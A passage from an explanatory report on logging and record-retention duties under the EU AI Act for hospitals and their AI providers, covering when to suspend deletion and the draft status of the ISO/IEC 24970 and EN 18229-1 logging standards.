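- **Stop deletion early.** A complaint, a recall or a cluster of similar errors should suspend the schedule for the affected records, at both the hospital and the provider.

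The hospital and the provider should settle much of this in their contract, including who holds each log and how much notice the provider gives before deleting anything. The hospital should also record why it chose each retention period, in case a regulator later thinks ten years was too long or a court thinks six months was too short.

### The unfinished logging standard

The AI Act leaves the technical details of logging to standards. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) said in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European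 version, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

Following ISO/IEC 24970 may not be enough to show compliance with the Act. According to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, the standard meant for that purpose is EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to the international one. EN 18229-1 was at an earlier stage than the international standard in May 2026, when standards bodies received the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment.

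VDE's summary of EN 18229-1 includes special rules for biometric identification and events that deployers need for monitoring. It does not mention a record of the user's final decision, so a hospital that wants one should not wait for the standard.
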